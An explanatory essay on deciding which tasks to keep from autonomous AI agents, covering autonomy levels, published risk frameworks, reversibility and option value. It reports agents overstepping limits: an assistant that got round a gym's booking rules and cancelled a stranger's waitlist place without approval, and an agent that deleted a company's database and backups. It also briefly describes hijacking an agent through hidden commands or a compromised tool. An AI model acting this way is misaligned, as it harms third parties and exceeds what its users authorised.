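# Which tasks should never be handed to autonomous agents, and how automation has been withdrawn after failures

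## What it means to hand a task to an agent, and what "never" can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to work towards a goal over several steps, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and handle some of their administration. Each organisation has to decide which tasks to keep from agents, which to allow under conditions, and what to do when an earlier decision proves wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the early 1950s, under the name "function allocation". Firms in finance, content moderation and industrial control have at times had to switch off automation they had come to rely on.

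Experts do not agree on one definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that use agents. The framework identifies some common features, namely a degree of independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes agents from chatbots by defining an agent as a model that chooses its own steps. Such a model makes a plan, acts, checks the result and corrects course, repeating this until it has finished or has to ask a person.

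### The task and the access that comes with it

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent would read the complaint, look up the order, decide whether the shop's policy allows a refund, and pay it if so. To do this, it would need access to the order database and the payment system, and a way to write to the customer. Anthropic makes the same point with travel expenses, noting that without tools its model Claude can read a receipt but cannot file it.

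The shop gives the agent a task and a set of permissions, and the permissions usually allow more than the task requires. Unless someone restricts it, a payment connection that can refund one order can refund every order of the past year. A login that lets the agent look up an address may also let it change the address. An agent's action space is everything it could do with the systems and permissions it has, whether or not its task calls for it. IMDA uses the term in much the same way, and distinguishes agents that can only read data from agents that can alter it, and agents confined to a sealed test environment from agents that can reach outside systems. "Computer use" agents have the widest action space, since they operate a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do whatever a person could do with that computer and browser.

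Two shops can both hand the task of issuing refunds to an agent and take on quite different risks. At one, the payment system accepts only refunds to the original card, for no more than the customer paid, up to $50. At the other, the agent has a finance clerk's login and a written instruction to be careful.

Delegation here means giving an agent a task and the authority and access to carry it out. Some definitions, such as the one in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), also include the transfer of responsibility and accountability. That fits delegation between people better than delegation to software. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. If the refund agent pays $10,000 to a fraudster, the shop bears the loss and an employee has to explain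 it.

### Degrees of autonomy

The shop must also decide on the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without asking. Autonomy depends partly on instructions (a detailed procedure leaves less room than "use your judgment") and partly on how closely a person is involved. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. It refers readers to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University that sets out five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

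| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Nearest level (IMDA) | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A clerk runs the case and calls on the agent for a summary or a draft reply |
| Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | Clerk and agent share the work; the agent asks before each payment, and the clerk can take over at any point |
| Consultant | None | The agent runs the case and seeks the clerk's opinion; the clerk can comment or pause it |
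| Approver | Agent operates, human approves | The agent pays small refunds alone and waits for approval above a set amount |
| Observer | Agent operates, human observes | The agent pays every refund; the clerk can read the log |

The two scales match only loosely at their lowest and highest levels. At IMDA's lowest level, a person reviews and approves every action, while the operator in the essay does most of the planning and calls on the agent when useful. At the highest level, IMDA requires no approvals but mentions audits after the fact. The observer in the essay can also read activity logs, but cannot steer the agent and can stop it only with an emergency off-switch.

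The essay's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job. Autonomy is also separate from access. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision with one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but far less power to change anything. The shop therefore has to set the refund agent's autonomy and access separately, because reducing one doesn't reduce the other. If the agent asks before every payment but holds the finance clerk's login, its safety depends on how carefully the clerk checks each request. The essay adds that, at the upper levels of autonomy, an agent that needs only a simple approval to take a risky action is about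 as risky as one that needs no approval.

Measuring autonomy is harder than naming its levels. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the evaluator sets a pass mark, *T*, for a group of tasks and first runs the agent without help. An agent that reaches *T* counts as observer-level. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, then in later rounds advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent reaches *T*. The result is the least human involvement with which the agent succeeds. This measure is flawed for an organization deciding what to permit, because an agent whose developers told it to stop and ask can come out at the same level as one that stops when it is stuck.

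### Why lists of abilities date

The obvious way to divide work is to give each job to whoever does it better. Ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, tried this for American air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). They considered people to have keener senses and to be better at recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgment. They considered machines faster and more powerful, and better at routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing many things at once. Taken literally, this means designers should automate everything machines do better and leave the rest to people.

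The group qualified its list with the remark that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". At the time, it reported, nobody had managed to build a machine capable of inductive reasoning. Sixty years later de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, granted that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers and that statistical prediction now competed with human judgment. They defended the list as a good rough description of what designers automate, and said that people still kept track of the bigger picture in highly automated systems by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. That view has dated too, because agents can now do some modest improvising, which the list assigned to people. In an example from Anthropic, a company's system flags a hotel charge, and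 Claude works out that it does not know the spending cap, asks whether it may fetch the expense policy, and revises its plan.

Fitts saw why this would keep happening. In a 1962 article that de Winter and Dodou quote, he reasoned that once psychologists understand how a person performs a function, engineers can use that model to build a machine that does the same. A function therefore stays in the human column only until that understanding exists. He called his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Machine learning has since reduced the need to understand how people do a task, because developers can train a model on examples of it instead.

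The 1951 report's claims about people have held up better than its claims about machines. Fitts and colleagues warned that people become bored and inattentive when they have little to do but watch, and called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. They also expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their skill at flying by hand. Both warnings apply however good the machine is, and both are relevant to the observer and approver levels in the table above.

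Later researchers replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and on that ground offers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. The model splits a job into stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage. The refund agent might gather the order history and compare it with the policy on its own, but only recommend a decision on a $2,000 claim.

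The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, includes a ten-level scale from this line of research. At the bottom, the system offers no help. At higher levels it lists options, narrows them to a few, suggests one, and then acts if the user approves. Above that it acts unless the user vetoes in time, then acts and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts without human intervention. The chapter also gives two rules for choosing a level. The first, a short form of Fitts's list, is to automate only what machines do well. The second is that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action. As machines improve, the first rule loosens more than the second, because a better agent reduces the uncertainty but not the harm from the errors that remain.

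That difference matters because inability now rules out far fewer tasks than it used to. In late 2026 agents write and run code, manage files and carry a job across several applications. Anthropic uses Claude to look for security vulnerabilities in open-source software. At Dayos, a Singapore automation company, an agent receives every internal IT request and handles the simplest 60 per cent without an engineer, according to IMDA. Even in physical work the obstacle is often cost. According to an Anthropic index, robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but compete on cost for only 0.3 per cent of them. Agents still misread instructions, and attackers can still trick them with commands hidden in an email or a web page. But a shop that keeps refunds from an agent because "AI can't do that" is probably relying on an outdated reason.

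### Three meanings of "never"

People who say that an agent should never do something may have any of three rules in mind.

An absolute exclusion is a task that no agent may perform, however skilled it is and whatever safeguards are in place. Suppose the shop decides that no agent may ever report a customer to the police for refund fraud. The owners think an accusation must come from a person whom the police can question and who has to stand by what they said. Even an agent that detected fraud perfectly would be barred, because the rule isn't based on doubts about accuracy.

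A conditional exclusion is a task that no agent may perform until stated conditions are shown to hold. Dayos, for example, keeps its agent away from production deployments (releasing changes to live systems), security changes and changes to permissions, which together make up about a tenth of its IT tickets. The wording in the case study that IMDA published, "Agent does not touch these", sounds absolute out of context, but Dayos ties the ban to the present maturity of the technology. It plans to reassess specific actions as safeguards, such as real-time anomaly detection, improve and are proven in real environments. The published account gives no figure for how well a safeguard must perform. Without one, a conditional exclusion can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, or be dropped when someone is in a hurry.

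A reserved step is a decision or action inside a larger task that a person must take, though an agent may prepare it. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax filings, company reports and property papers and to draft a memo on where their wealth came from. According to IMDA, the agents have "no decision authority", and designated reviewers validate and approve the result. The agents do most of the work, but people also check it at critical points along the way.

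Confusion arises partly because people mix different reasons for saying "never". Tomašev and colleagues observe that fully autonomous agents would need to be trusted with moral decisions, and add that this "may not be something we ever choose to permit". That reads like an absolute exclusion, but the reason they give is that current agents severely lack the capacity for such decisions. Better agents might have that capacity, and a reader cannot tell whether Tomašev and colleagues would still object to trusting them.

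People who say "never" also forbid different things. Feng and colleagues cite researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. This rules out a level of autonomy rather than any particular task, so a shop could accept it and still use agents for all its work, provided that people kept some control over each agent.

Suppose everyone at a meeting in the shop agrees that an agent should never pay refunds, but they mean different things by it. The head of security objects to an agent holding unrestricted payment credentials and would accept a technical cap. The head of finance wants six months of trial results first. The head of customer service would let the agent prepare every case, as long as a person makes the final decision on the large ones. The founder thinks a customer with a grievance is owed a human being, whatever the trials show. The minutes record only a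 unanimous decision. If somebody proposes a year later to lift the ban because the new model is much better, that argument addresses only the head of finance's objection.

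## Published frameworks for sorting tasks

The shop's managers could start from a published framework. Some researchers have asked which tasks people want to hand over. Others have listed the features of a task that should determine how someone delegates it. IMDA asks organisations to estimate how likely and how damaging a failure would be. A group of national cyber security agencies advises keeping agents to low-risk work.

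### What people want to hand over

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, studied preferences before companies sold agents built on language models. They wrote for AI researchers and the public, and disclaimed any wish to dictate how the technology should develop. They proposed that four factors shape a person's willingness to delegate:

- **Motivation:** how much the person enjoys or values doing the task.
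- **Difficulty:** the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes.
- **Risk:** how easily it could fail, how much harm would follow, and whether someone would have to answer for it.
- **Trust:** whether the person believes that the AI is able, can explain itself and will protect their interests.

To test this, Lubars and Tan listed 100 tasks, from scheduling a meeting to serving on a jury, and recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task on the factors and then chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person's help, and full automation. Half imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. Lubars and Tan kept 992 of the 1,000 responses.

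On their scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), the most common answer was 2. No task reached an average of 3.5, the level they counted as an overall preference for full automation. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3, while explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options to a patient averaged 1.4.

Trust in the machine's ability had the strongest link with willingness to delegate, with a correlation of 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else. The higher figure accounts for only about a third of the variation in answers. Risk had no statistically significant link. Because Lubars and Tan ran 25 tests, they lowered the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance to 0.2 per cent. Three weak negative correlations with risk in the second group, between −0.11 and −0.14, met only the usual threshold.

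People may still take risk into account. Lubars and Tan expected people to need more trust in the machine before giving it a dangerous task. A simple correlation between risk and delegation can miss this effect, and they had too little data to test for it directly. The averages for single tasks are also rough, because each task got about five responses and respondents often disagreed.

The bedtime story example shows most clearly that willingness to delegate a task doesn't depend only on how risky people think it is. Respondents considered reading to their child less risky than scheduling the business meeting, but they were much less willing to delegate it (1.8 against 3) because they wanted to do it themselves.

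Later surveys asked about agents and about people's own jobs. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. For 46.1 per cent of 844 tasks, the workers' average desire for automation was above 3 ("moderately") on a five-point scale, but only about 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 ("a lot") or more. The questions differed from those asked in 2019, which may explain some of the apparent large shift since then. On 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

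Shao and colleagues combined the workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what agents could do. Tasks that agents could do went into a "Green Light" zone if workers wanted to give them up and a "Red Light" zone if workers wanted to keep them. The two zones differ only in what workers wanted, though a manager could easily mistake the labels for safety ratings. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks where they feared for their jobs, and neither reason has much to do with the damage an agent might cause. Shao and colleagues also told workers in the survey question to suppose that an AI system "can do this task for you completely", which set aside the possibility of failure.

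The green zone deserves as much suspicion as the red zone. Workers gave repetitiveness as a reason in 46.6 per cent of the responses that favoured automation at least moderately. Checking large refunds is also repetitive, so the shop's clerks might gladly hand it over even though it is the shop's main defence against fraud.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended the question to private life. They asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses of an agent across nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. Trust was again associated with willingness to delegate. Concern about privacy varied widely between areas, but it was not associated with willingness to delegate once they controlled for other factors. In written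 comments, people often accepted an agent doing most of a task if they kept some involvement or the final say, which amounts to asking for a reserved step.

An organisation can use such surveys to predict where staff or customers will resist an agent. But the respondents were not assessing whether anyone could notice or undo a mistake, so the organisation needs another source for that.

### Features of the task

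Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of tasks. They write mainly for developers of systems in which agents pass work to other agents, but they intend the framework to cover people too. Six characteristics describe the work and what it consumes: complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources it needs and the constraints on how it may be done. Criticality is how severe a failure would be. Verifiability and reversibility mean roughly what they mean here. Contextuality is how much background the task requires and how sensitive that background is, and subjectivity is how much success depends on taste.

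Working through the list gives a developer terms for the delegation, such as how much autonomy to grant and how closely to monitor the work. Tomašev and colleagues set the strictest terms for irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation, and require the agent to obtain explicit confirmation before it acts. If a task goes wrong, the system may pass it to another agent if it is reversible, but must stop at once or call a person if it is irreversible and critical.

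They also propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. Suppose a customer's assistant engages a second agent, which engages a third. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or halt and ask the customer for new authority. The first option works only if someone with money will cover the agent's liabilities. Elsewhere they suggest insurance and deposits that an agent forfeits if its work is bad, which could compensate a customer for a lost database but not restore it.

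For tasks that are hard to check, they propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a task should be delegated only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated software test. For a refund request, the shop could separately check records for whether the order exists, whether the courier delivered it and whether the amount exceeds the price paid. The shop would still find it hard to check whether the vase arrived broken, however finely it divided the work.

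Read strictly, this leaves a task with people as long as there is no way to check it. But Tomašev and colleagues also allow hard-to-verify tasks, such as open-ended research, to go to highly trusted agents or proceed under expensive oversight. They provide for panels of human experts or AI agents to settle disputes about subjective work. They set a lower limit, below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks can skip the procedure because the overhead would outweigh their value. They set no upper limit, though they note that monitoring costs may make a person the cheaper choice for high-consequence work.

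### Likelihood and impact

In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA revised its guide for organisations that use agents. The guide uses conventional risk assessment, with factors chosen for agents.

| Factors that make a failure worse | Factors that make a failure likelier |
|---|---|
| A field or use with little tolerance for error | Freedom for the agent to set its own steps |
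| Access to sensitive data | A complex task |
| Access to external systems | Exposure to external systems |
| Power to change data, or a wide range of possible actions | An outside supplier, which may limit what the organisation can see and control |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | A complex system, such as several interacting agents |

External systems are in both columns because an agent with access to them can leak data or disrupt them, and attackers can reach the agent through them. The refund agent does badly on most of the left-hand column because it reads customers' details, changes records and pays out money. Having it follow a fixed procedure would help with the right-hand column.

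IMDA attaches no scale or weights to these factors. It warns that some uses don't suit agents and that ordinary software with fixed rules may serve better, but it doesn't say at what level of risk this applies. Once an organisation has limited what its agent can do, it must decide for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

Dayos had to supply the missing step by scoring each type of IT ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review everything the agent does. The scores sorted the tickets into three tiers. Dayos lets its agent close simple tickets and keeps it from the riskiest. In the middle tier, about 30 per cent of tickets, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The case study in the framework gives the questions and the tiers but not the cut-off scores.

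The scoring also depends on which consequences the assessor considers. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. If an impostor tricks the agent into resetting a password, a second reset locks the impostor out but can't retrieve any data they copied in between.

### A limit on risk

The strictest advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The directorate wrote it with its counterparts in the rest of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The agencies advise governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, mainly on security. They say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.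 They also suggest considering other solutions first, including abolishing a repetitive process that has little value.

One of their scenarios shows why they emphasise access. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and, for convenience, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to gain the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Someone who assessed the risk only from the agent's routine purchases would have missed most of it.

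The agencies don't define "low-risk", and later parts of their guidance are hard to reconcile with the rule. They advise human approval before high-impact actions, and agreement among several agents as well before high-stakes ones. An organisation that kept agents to low-risk tasks would seldom need either. The agencies may be thinking of a modest task that contains one dangerous step, since they also want controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier work on its own. Or they may expect organisations to go beyond the rule and want them to do so carefully.

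The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners exclude tasks only conditionally. They urge caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but don't say how to tell when that has happened. Their unconditional "never" applies to access, so it restricts what an agent can reach during any task.

A company that strictly followed the Five Eyes rule would probably keep payroll from an agent, but IMDA presents a payroll agent as an example of good controls. Its case study, published in the same month, covers Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong whose agent calculates salaries, checks expense claims and pays the staff. IMDA describes the process as high-stakes. A human resources director authorises each monthly run and sets a ceiling on the total payment. The staff's personal data stay inside secure hardware, where the agent cannot read them, and the hardware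 blocks any action outside the authorisation.

### What the frameworks leave open

| | Lubars and Tan | Tomašev and colleagues | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversibility** | Not asked | A task characteristic; confirmation before irreversible actions | An impact factor; approval before irreversible actions | Part of classifying actions; approval where reversal is difficult |
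| **Blast radius** | Only as the harm a failure would do | Criticality, with narrow permissions | Access to data and systems, and scope of actions | Named directly; isolation and minimal privileges |
| **Verifiability** | Not asked | A task characteristic; split the task until each part has a check | Not a risk factor; testing and review come later, as safeguards | Not used to sort tasks; checks on outputs come later |
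| **Tacit knowledge** | Not named; expertise and social skill come nearest | Not named; contextuality and subjectivity come nearest | Not named; loss of staff skills is a side effect to manage | Not named |
| **Accountability** | Whether someone must answer for a failure | Liability firebreaks and records of who delegated what | Stays with the organisation and its overseers | A named owner for errors, and detailed logs |
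| **Where the answer becomes "never"** | Nowhere | Nowhere explicit | Nowhere; the organisation judges what is tolerable | Broad access; also, for now, tasks above an undefined "low" risk |

The gaps in the last row are reasonable, because a bank and a gift shop can survive very different losses and a framework meant for both can hardly name one figure. Without one, though, two managers could apply the same ten factors to the refund agent, reach opposite conclusions, and each claim to have followed the guidance. Grading also lets one strength offset an unrelated weakness. If risk combines likelihood with impact, a better model lowers the score even when the worst possible error would do as much damage as before. An organisation can prevent this by setting requirements in advance, such as a maximum loss, that a task must meet whatever its other scores.

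The gap on tacit knowledge is harder to excuse. Tomašev and colleagues use "contextuality" to cover the background an agent needs, much of which someone could supply. Tacit knowledge has never been written down, so the delegator may not realise it is missing. IMDA touches on this problem in a case study of X0PA, which sells recruitment software. X0PA trains its users to recognise when an agent has misread an unusual career or missed something in how a candidate communicates. Some of what an experienced recruiter notices in these cases is probably tacit. IMDA's framework handles this through reviewer training, so a firm could work through all the risk factors and approve the agent before asking what its recruiters know.

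## Reversibility and blast radius: how much damage remains after the agent is stopped

Published frameworks mostly list reversibility and blast radius as separate factors. An organisation needs both to work out what an error would finally cost. A fast agent with wide access may do little lasting harm if people can easily undo everything it does. A slow, closely confined agent may do a great deal if its one action is to sign a ten-year lease. A single estimate can hold both criteria:

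*lasting loss = damage per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop) × share that cannot be recovered + cost of recovery*

Damage per minute is the value of the wrong results an agent produces in a minute, including losses to customers and strangers. Minutes to detect cover the time from the first wrong action until somebody who can intervene knows about it, so an unread alert doesn't count as detection. Minutes to stop cover the time from then until the last wrong action takes effect, including time spent finding the person with the password. The share that cannot be recovered is the fraction of the damage that remains after every reasonable attempt at repair. The cost of recovery is what the repair takes in staff time, fees and lost trade, which the organisation pays even if it recovers everything else.

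With worst-case figures, damage per minute multiplied by the total minutes gives the blast radius. The other two terms measure reversibility.

### A worked example

The more careful of the two online shops has a payment system that accepts only refunds to the original card, up to $50. Suppose a change in the returns policy confuses the agent and it starts to approve claims it should refuse, two a minute at an average of $40, so the damage is $80 a minute. The shop checks its accounts in the evening, so nobody notices for 540 minutes. The clerk on duty can't switch the agent off, and reaching the manager who can takes another 60 minutes. By then the agent has paid 1,200 wrong refunds worth $48,000. The shop gets half the money back and spends $5 on each case, or $6,000 in all.

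The lasting loss is 80 × 600 × 0.5 + 6,000 = $30,000. Each minute of error costs the shop $50, of which $40 is money it never recovers and $10 goes to later work.

The shop could reduce any of the terms. The costs below are invented, and assume one error of this kind a year.

| Measure | What changes | Yearly cost | Lasting loss | Saved per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $30,000 | – |
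| Alert on unusual refund totals | 540 minutes to detect become 30 | $600 | $4,500 | $42.50 |
| Off-switch for the clerk on duty | 60 minutes to stop become 5 | $200 | $27,250 | $13.75 |
| 24-hour hold on every refund | The shop can cancel all the wrong payments | $5,000 in annoyed customers | $6,000 | $4.80 |
| Half as many refunds a minute | $80 a minute becomes $40 | $4,000 in clerks' time | $15,000 | $3.75 |

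Earlier detection is by far the cheapest improvement here. Adding the off-switch reduces the loss to $1,750. The 24-hour hold, which looked worth its price at the start, would then cost $5,000 to save only $1,400 a year, because the terms multiply and little loss is left for it to prevent. A shop should therefore recalculate after each measure instead of buying everything on the list.

A faster alarm doesn't help when an agent deletes a database, because one action does all the damage. The owner has to restrict the agent's access or improve recovery instead. The formula's terms also affect each other. The share of the damage that nobody can recover often grows with every hour of delay, as fraudsters empty their accounts and backup systems overwrite old copies. The formula gives the loss from one error but not the probability of that error. An organisation deciding what to permit should use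 the worst plausible values, since average values give only the loss from a typical failure.

### Undone in the system and undone in effect

The unrecoverable share is the easiest term in the formula to underestimate. Tomašev and colleagues classify drafting an email as reversible and sending it as irreversible, but an agent with access to the mail system can go from drafting to sending with a single command.

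Restoring a system to its earlier state undoes an action technically, but the action's effects are undone only when the people concerned are where they would have been if it had never happened.

| Action | How someone might undo it technically | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Recall the message, if the mail system allows it | The recipient has read it, forwarded it or acted on it |
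| Signing a contract | Cancel, if the terms or the other party permit | A penalty, or a supplier who has already bought materials |
| Buying shares | Sell them again | The change in price, and two sets of fees |
| Cancelling a stranger's place in a queue | Add the name again | The place itself, if someone else has taken it |

The last row resembles a reported incident in Australia in August 2026. A man whom ABC News called Andrew used OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act as a personal assistant, to book his gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent found a way round the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. In its answer, quoted in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent said that the booking system did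 not check who was cancelling a reservation and that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The cancellation had gone through, so Andrew was now third. He asked the agent to undo it, and it replied that it could not add the person back.

The story rests on Andrew's account and screenshots, and he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) took the report seriously enough to issue a notice the next day. It pointed out that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

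The gym's staff could presumably have restored the name in a minute. The agent could not, because it had found a way to cancel other people's reservations but none to create them. Someone assessing a task therefore has to ask who can undo an action, and whether that person would hear about it in time. They also have to count the losses of everyone affected. Andrew gained a place, so an estimate limited to his own losses would have been zero or less.

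### Small steps that add up

A series of actions can be irreversible even if each one is easy to reverse. Suppose an agent tidies a shop's customer records and introduces a few errors each day. A clerk who spots an error can correct it in seconds. After six months, hundreds of errors are scattered among thousands of genuine changes made by staff and customers. Restoring the records from before the agent started would erase the genuine changes too, and finding the errors by hand could cost more than the records are worth.

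Mistaken refunds can add up in the same way. The shop can absorb one of $40 and perhaps ask for it back, but enough of them in a week leave it unable to pay its suppliers. An agent may also give ten answers about a customer that are each harmless but together reveal where she lives. In each case, a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would never apply, because no single action qualifies. The organisation also needs limits on totals, such as how many records an agent may change before someone compares a sample with the originals, or how much it may pay out in a week.

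### Backups

Deletions are usually called reversible because the data is backed up, but until somebody has restored the data from a backup, the organisation should estimate the damage as if the backup did not exist. The copying may have stopped months ago, missed a folder, or produced files that nobody can open. The agent may also have access to the backup, as it did at the software company PocketOS, where an agent deleted the live database and its backups together in 2026. A trial restoration also shows how much data comes back and what it costs to restore, which are two of the figures in the formula.

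In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing its sources, reported that the Swedish production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the whole edited season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition. The premiere was set for 22 November, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI.

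Five days after those reports, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, and TV4 moved the launch to 2027.

TV4 investigated its own programme, but the only evidence against its finding is an early report from unnamed people. The case is therefore poor evidence that agents delete things, but it is still good evidence about reversibility, since a failed backup does the same harm whoever deletes the files. Having the raw footage limited the permanent loss, but recovery required a second edit and the programme missed a season.

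### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, and the typical example was an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of calls, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

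The 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 actions in the sample, is a share of calls, whereas organisations delegate whole tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls during a job would have a 55 per cent chance of making at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are surely not spread evenly, since a programming agent can edit files all day without doing anything permanent, while a customer service agent may send an email in every case it handles. Programming made up nearly half the sample, and Anthropic acknowledges that sampling by call gives extra weight to long jobs with many repeated edits. The researchers also couldn't link calls into sessions, so they couldn't see damage that builds up from small steps.

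For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying data, and they checked Claude's labels against internal data only where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below the estimated 73 per cent. The estimate was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. The researchers could not tell whether actions such as financial trades really took place, so some of the riskiest may have been tests. A model that sees one call at a time would also have trouble recognising when someone could technically undo an action but not its effects. For example, removing a name from a waiting list looks like a routine edit.

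All the data came from one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have spread to more kinds of work since. Still, the study suggests that most of what these agents did was easy to undo. An organisation can therefore set strict rules for irreversible actions while interrupting few of an agent's actions overall.

### The value of waiting

An action that cannot be made reversible may still be postponed. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), worked out what postponement is worth when a developer wants to build on wild land. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Leaving the land alone keeps open the choice to build later, a benefit economists call "option value". A developer who builds cannot restore the land after learning that it was worth more wild.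 Both papers showed that a planner who simply averages the possible outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner does not mind risk.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old project files. If nobody needs them, the company saves $10,000 in storage costs. If somebody does, it loses $30,000. There is an 80% chance that nobody needs them.

- Deleting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
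- Waiting a month to ask every department costs 1 and settles the question. The company then deletes the files only if nobody needs them, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7.

Deleting now has a positive average value, so a manager who compared it only with never deleting would approve. But waiting is worth 5 more, because it costs 1 and removes a one-in-five chance of losing 30, which is worth 6. If the other figures stay the same, waiting is better unless the chance of the bad case is below one in 30. Waiting is still better if the departments remember only two-thirds of the files they need, so that the company still makes the mistake in a third of the bad cases. It is then worth 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, compared with 2 for deleting now.

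If the company could instead restore the files at once for a cost of 2, deleting now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, slightly more than waiting. This is a good reason to let an agent act immediately when people can undo its work and to slow it down when they can't, even if it is equally accurate in both cases. Speed is also worth less than it seems for irreversible work, because the agent saves a few minutes on a decision that would benefit from a month's delay.

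Waiting has value only if someone learns something in the meantime. A company that postpones the deletion, asks nobody and then goes ahead has reduced a value of 2 to 1. In some tasks the delay itself does irreversible harm. If a bank makes its agent wait for a clerk before blocking a stolen card, the thief has time to spend the money. Blocking an honest customer's card by mistake causes an inconvenience that the bank can end with a phone call.

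### Losses that end the game

Averages, with or without option value, assume that a loss today can be set against gains later. Bankruptcy and death break that assumption.

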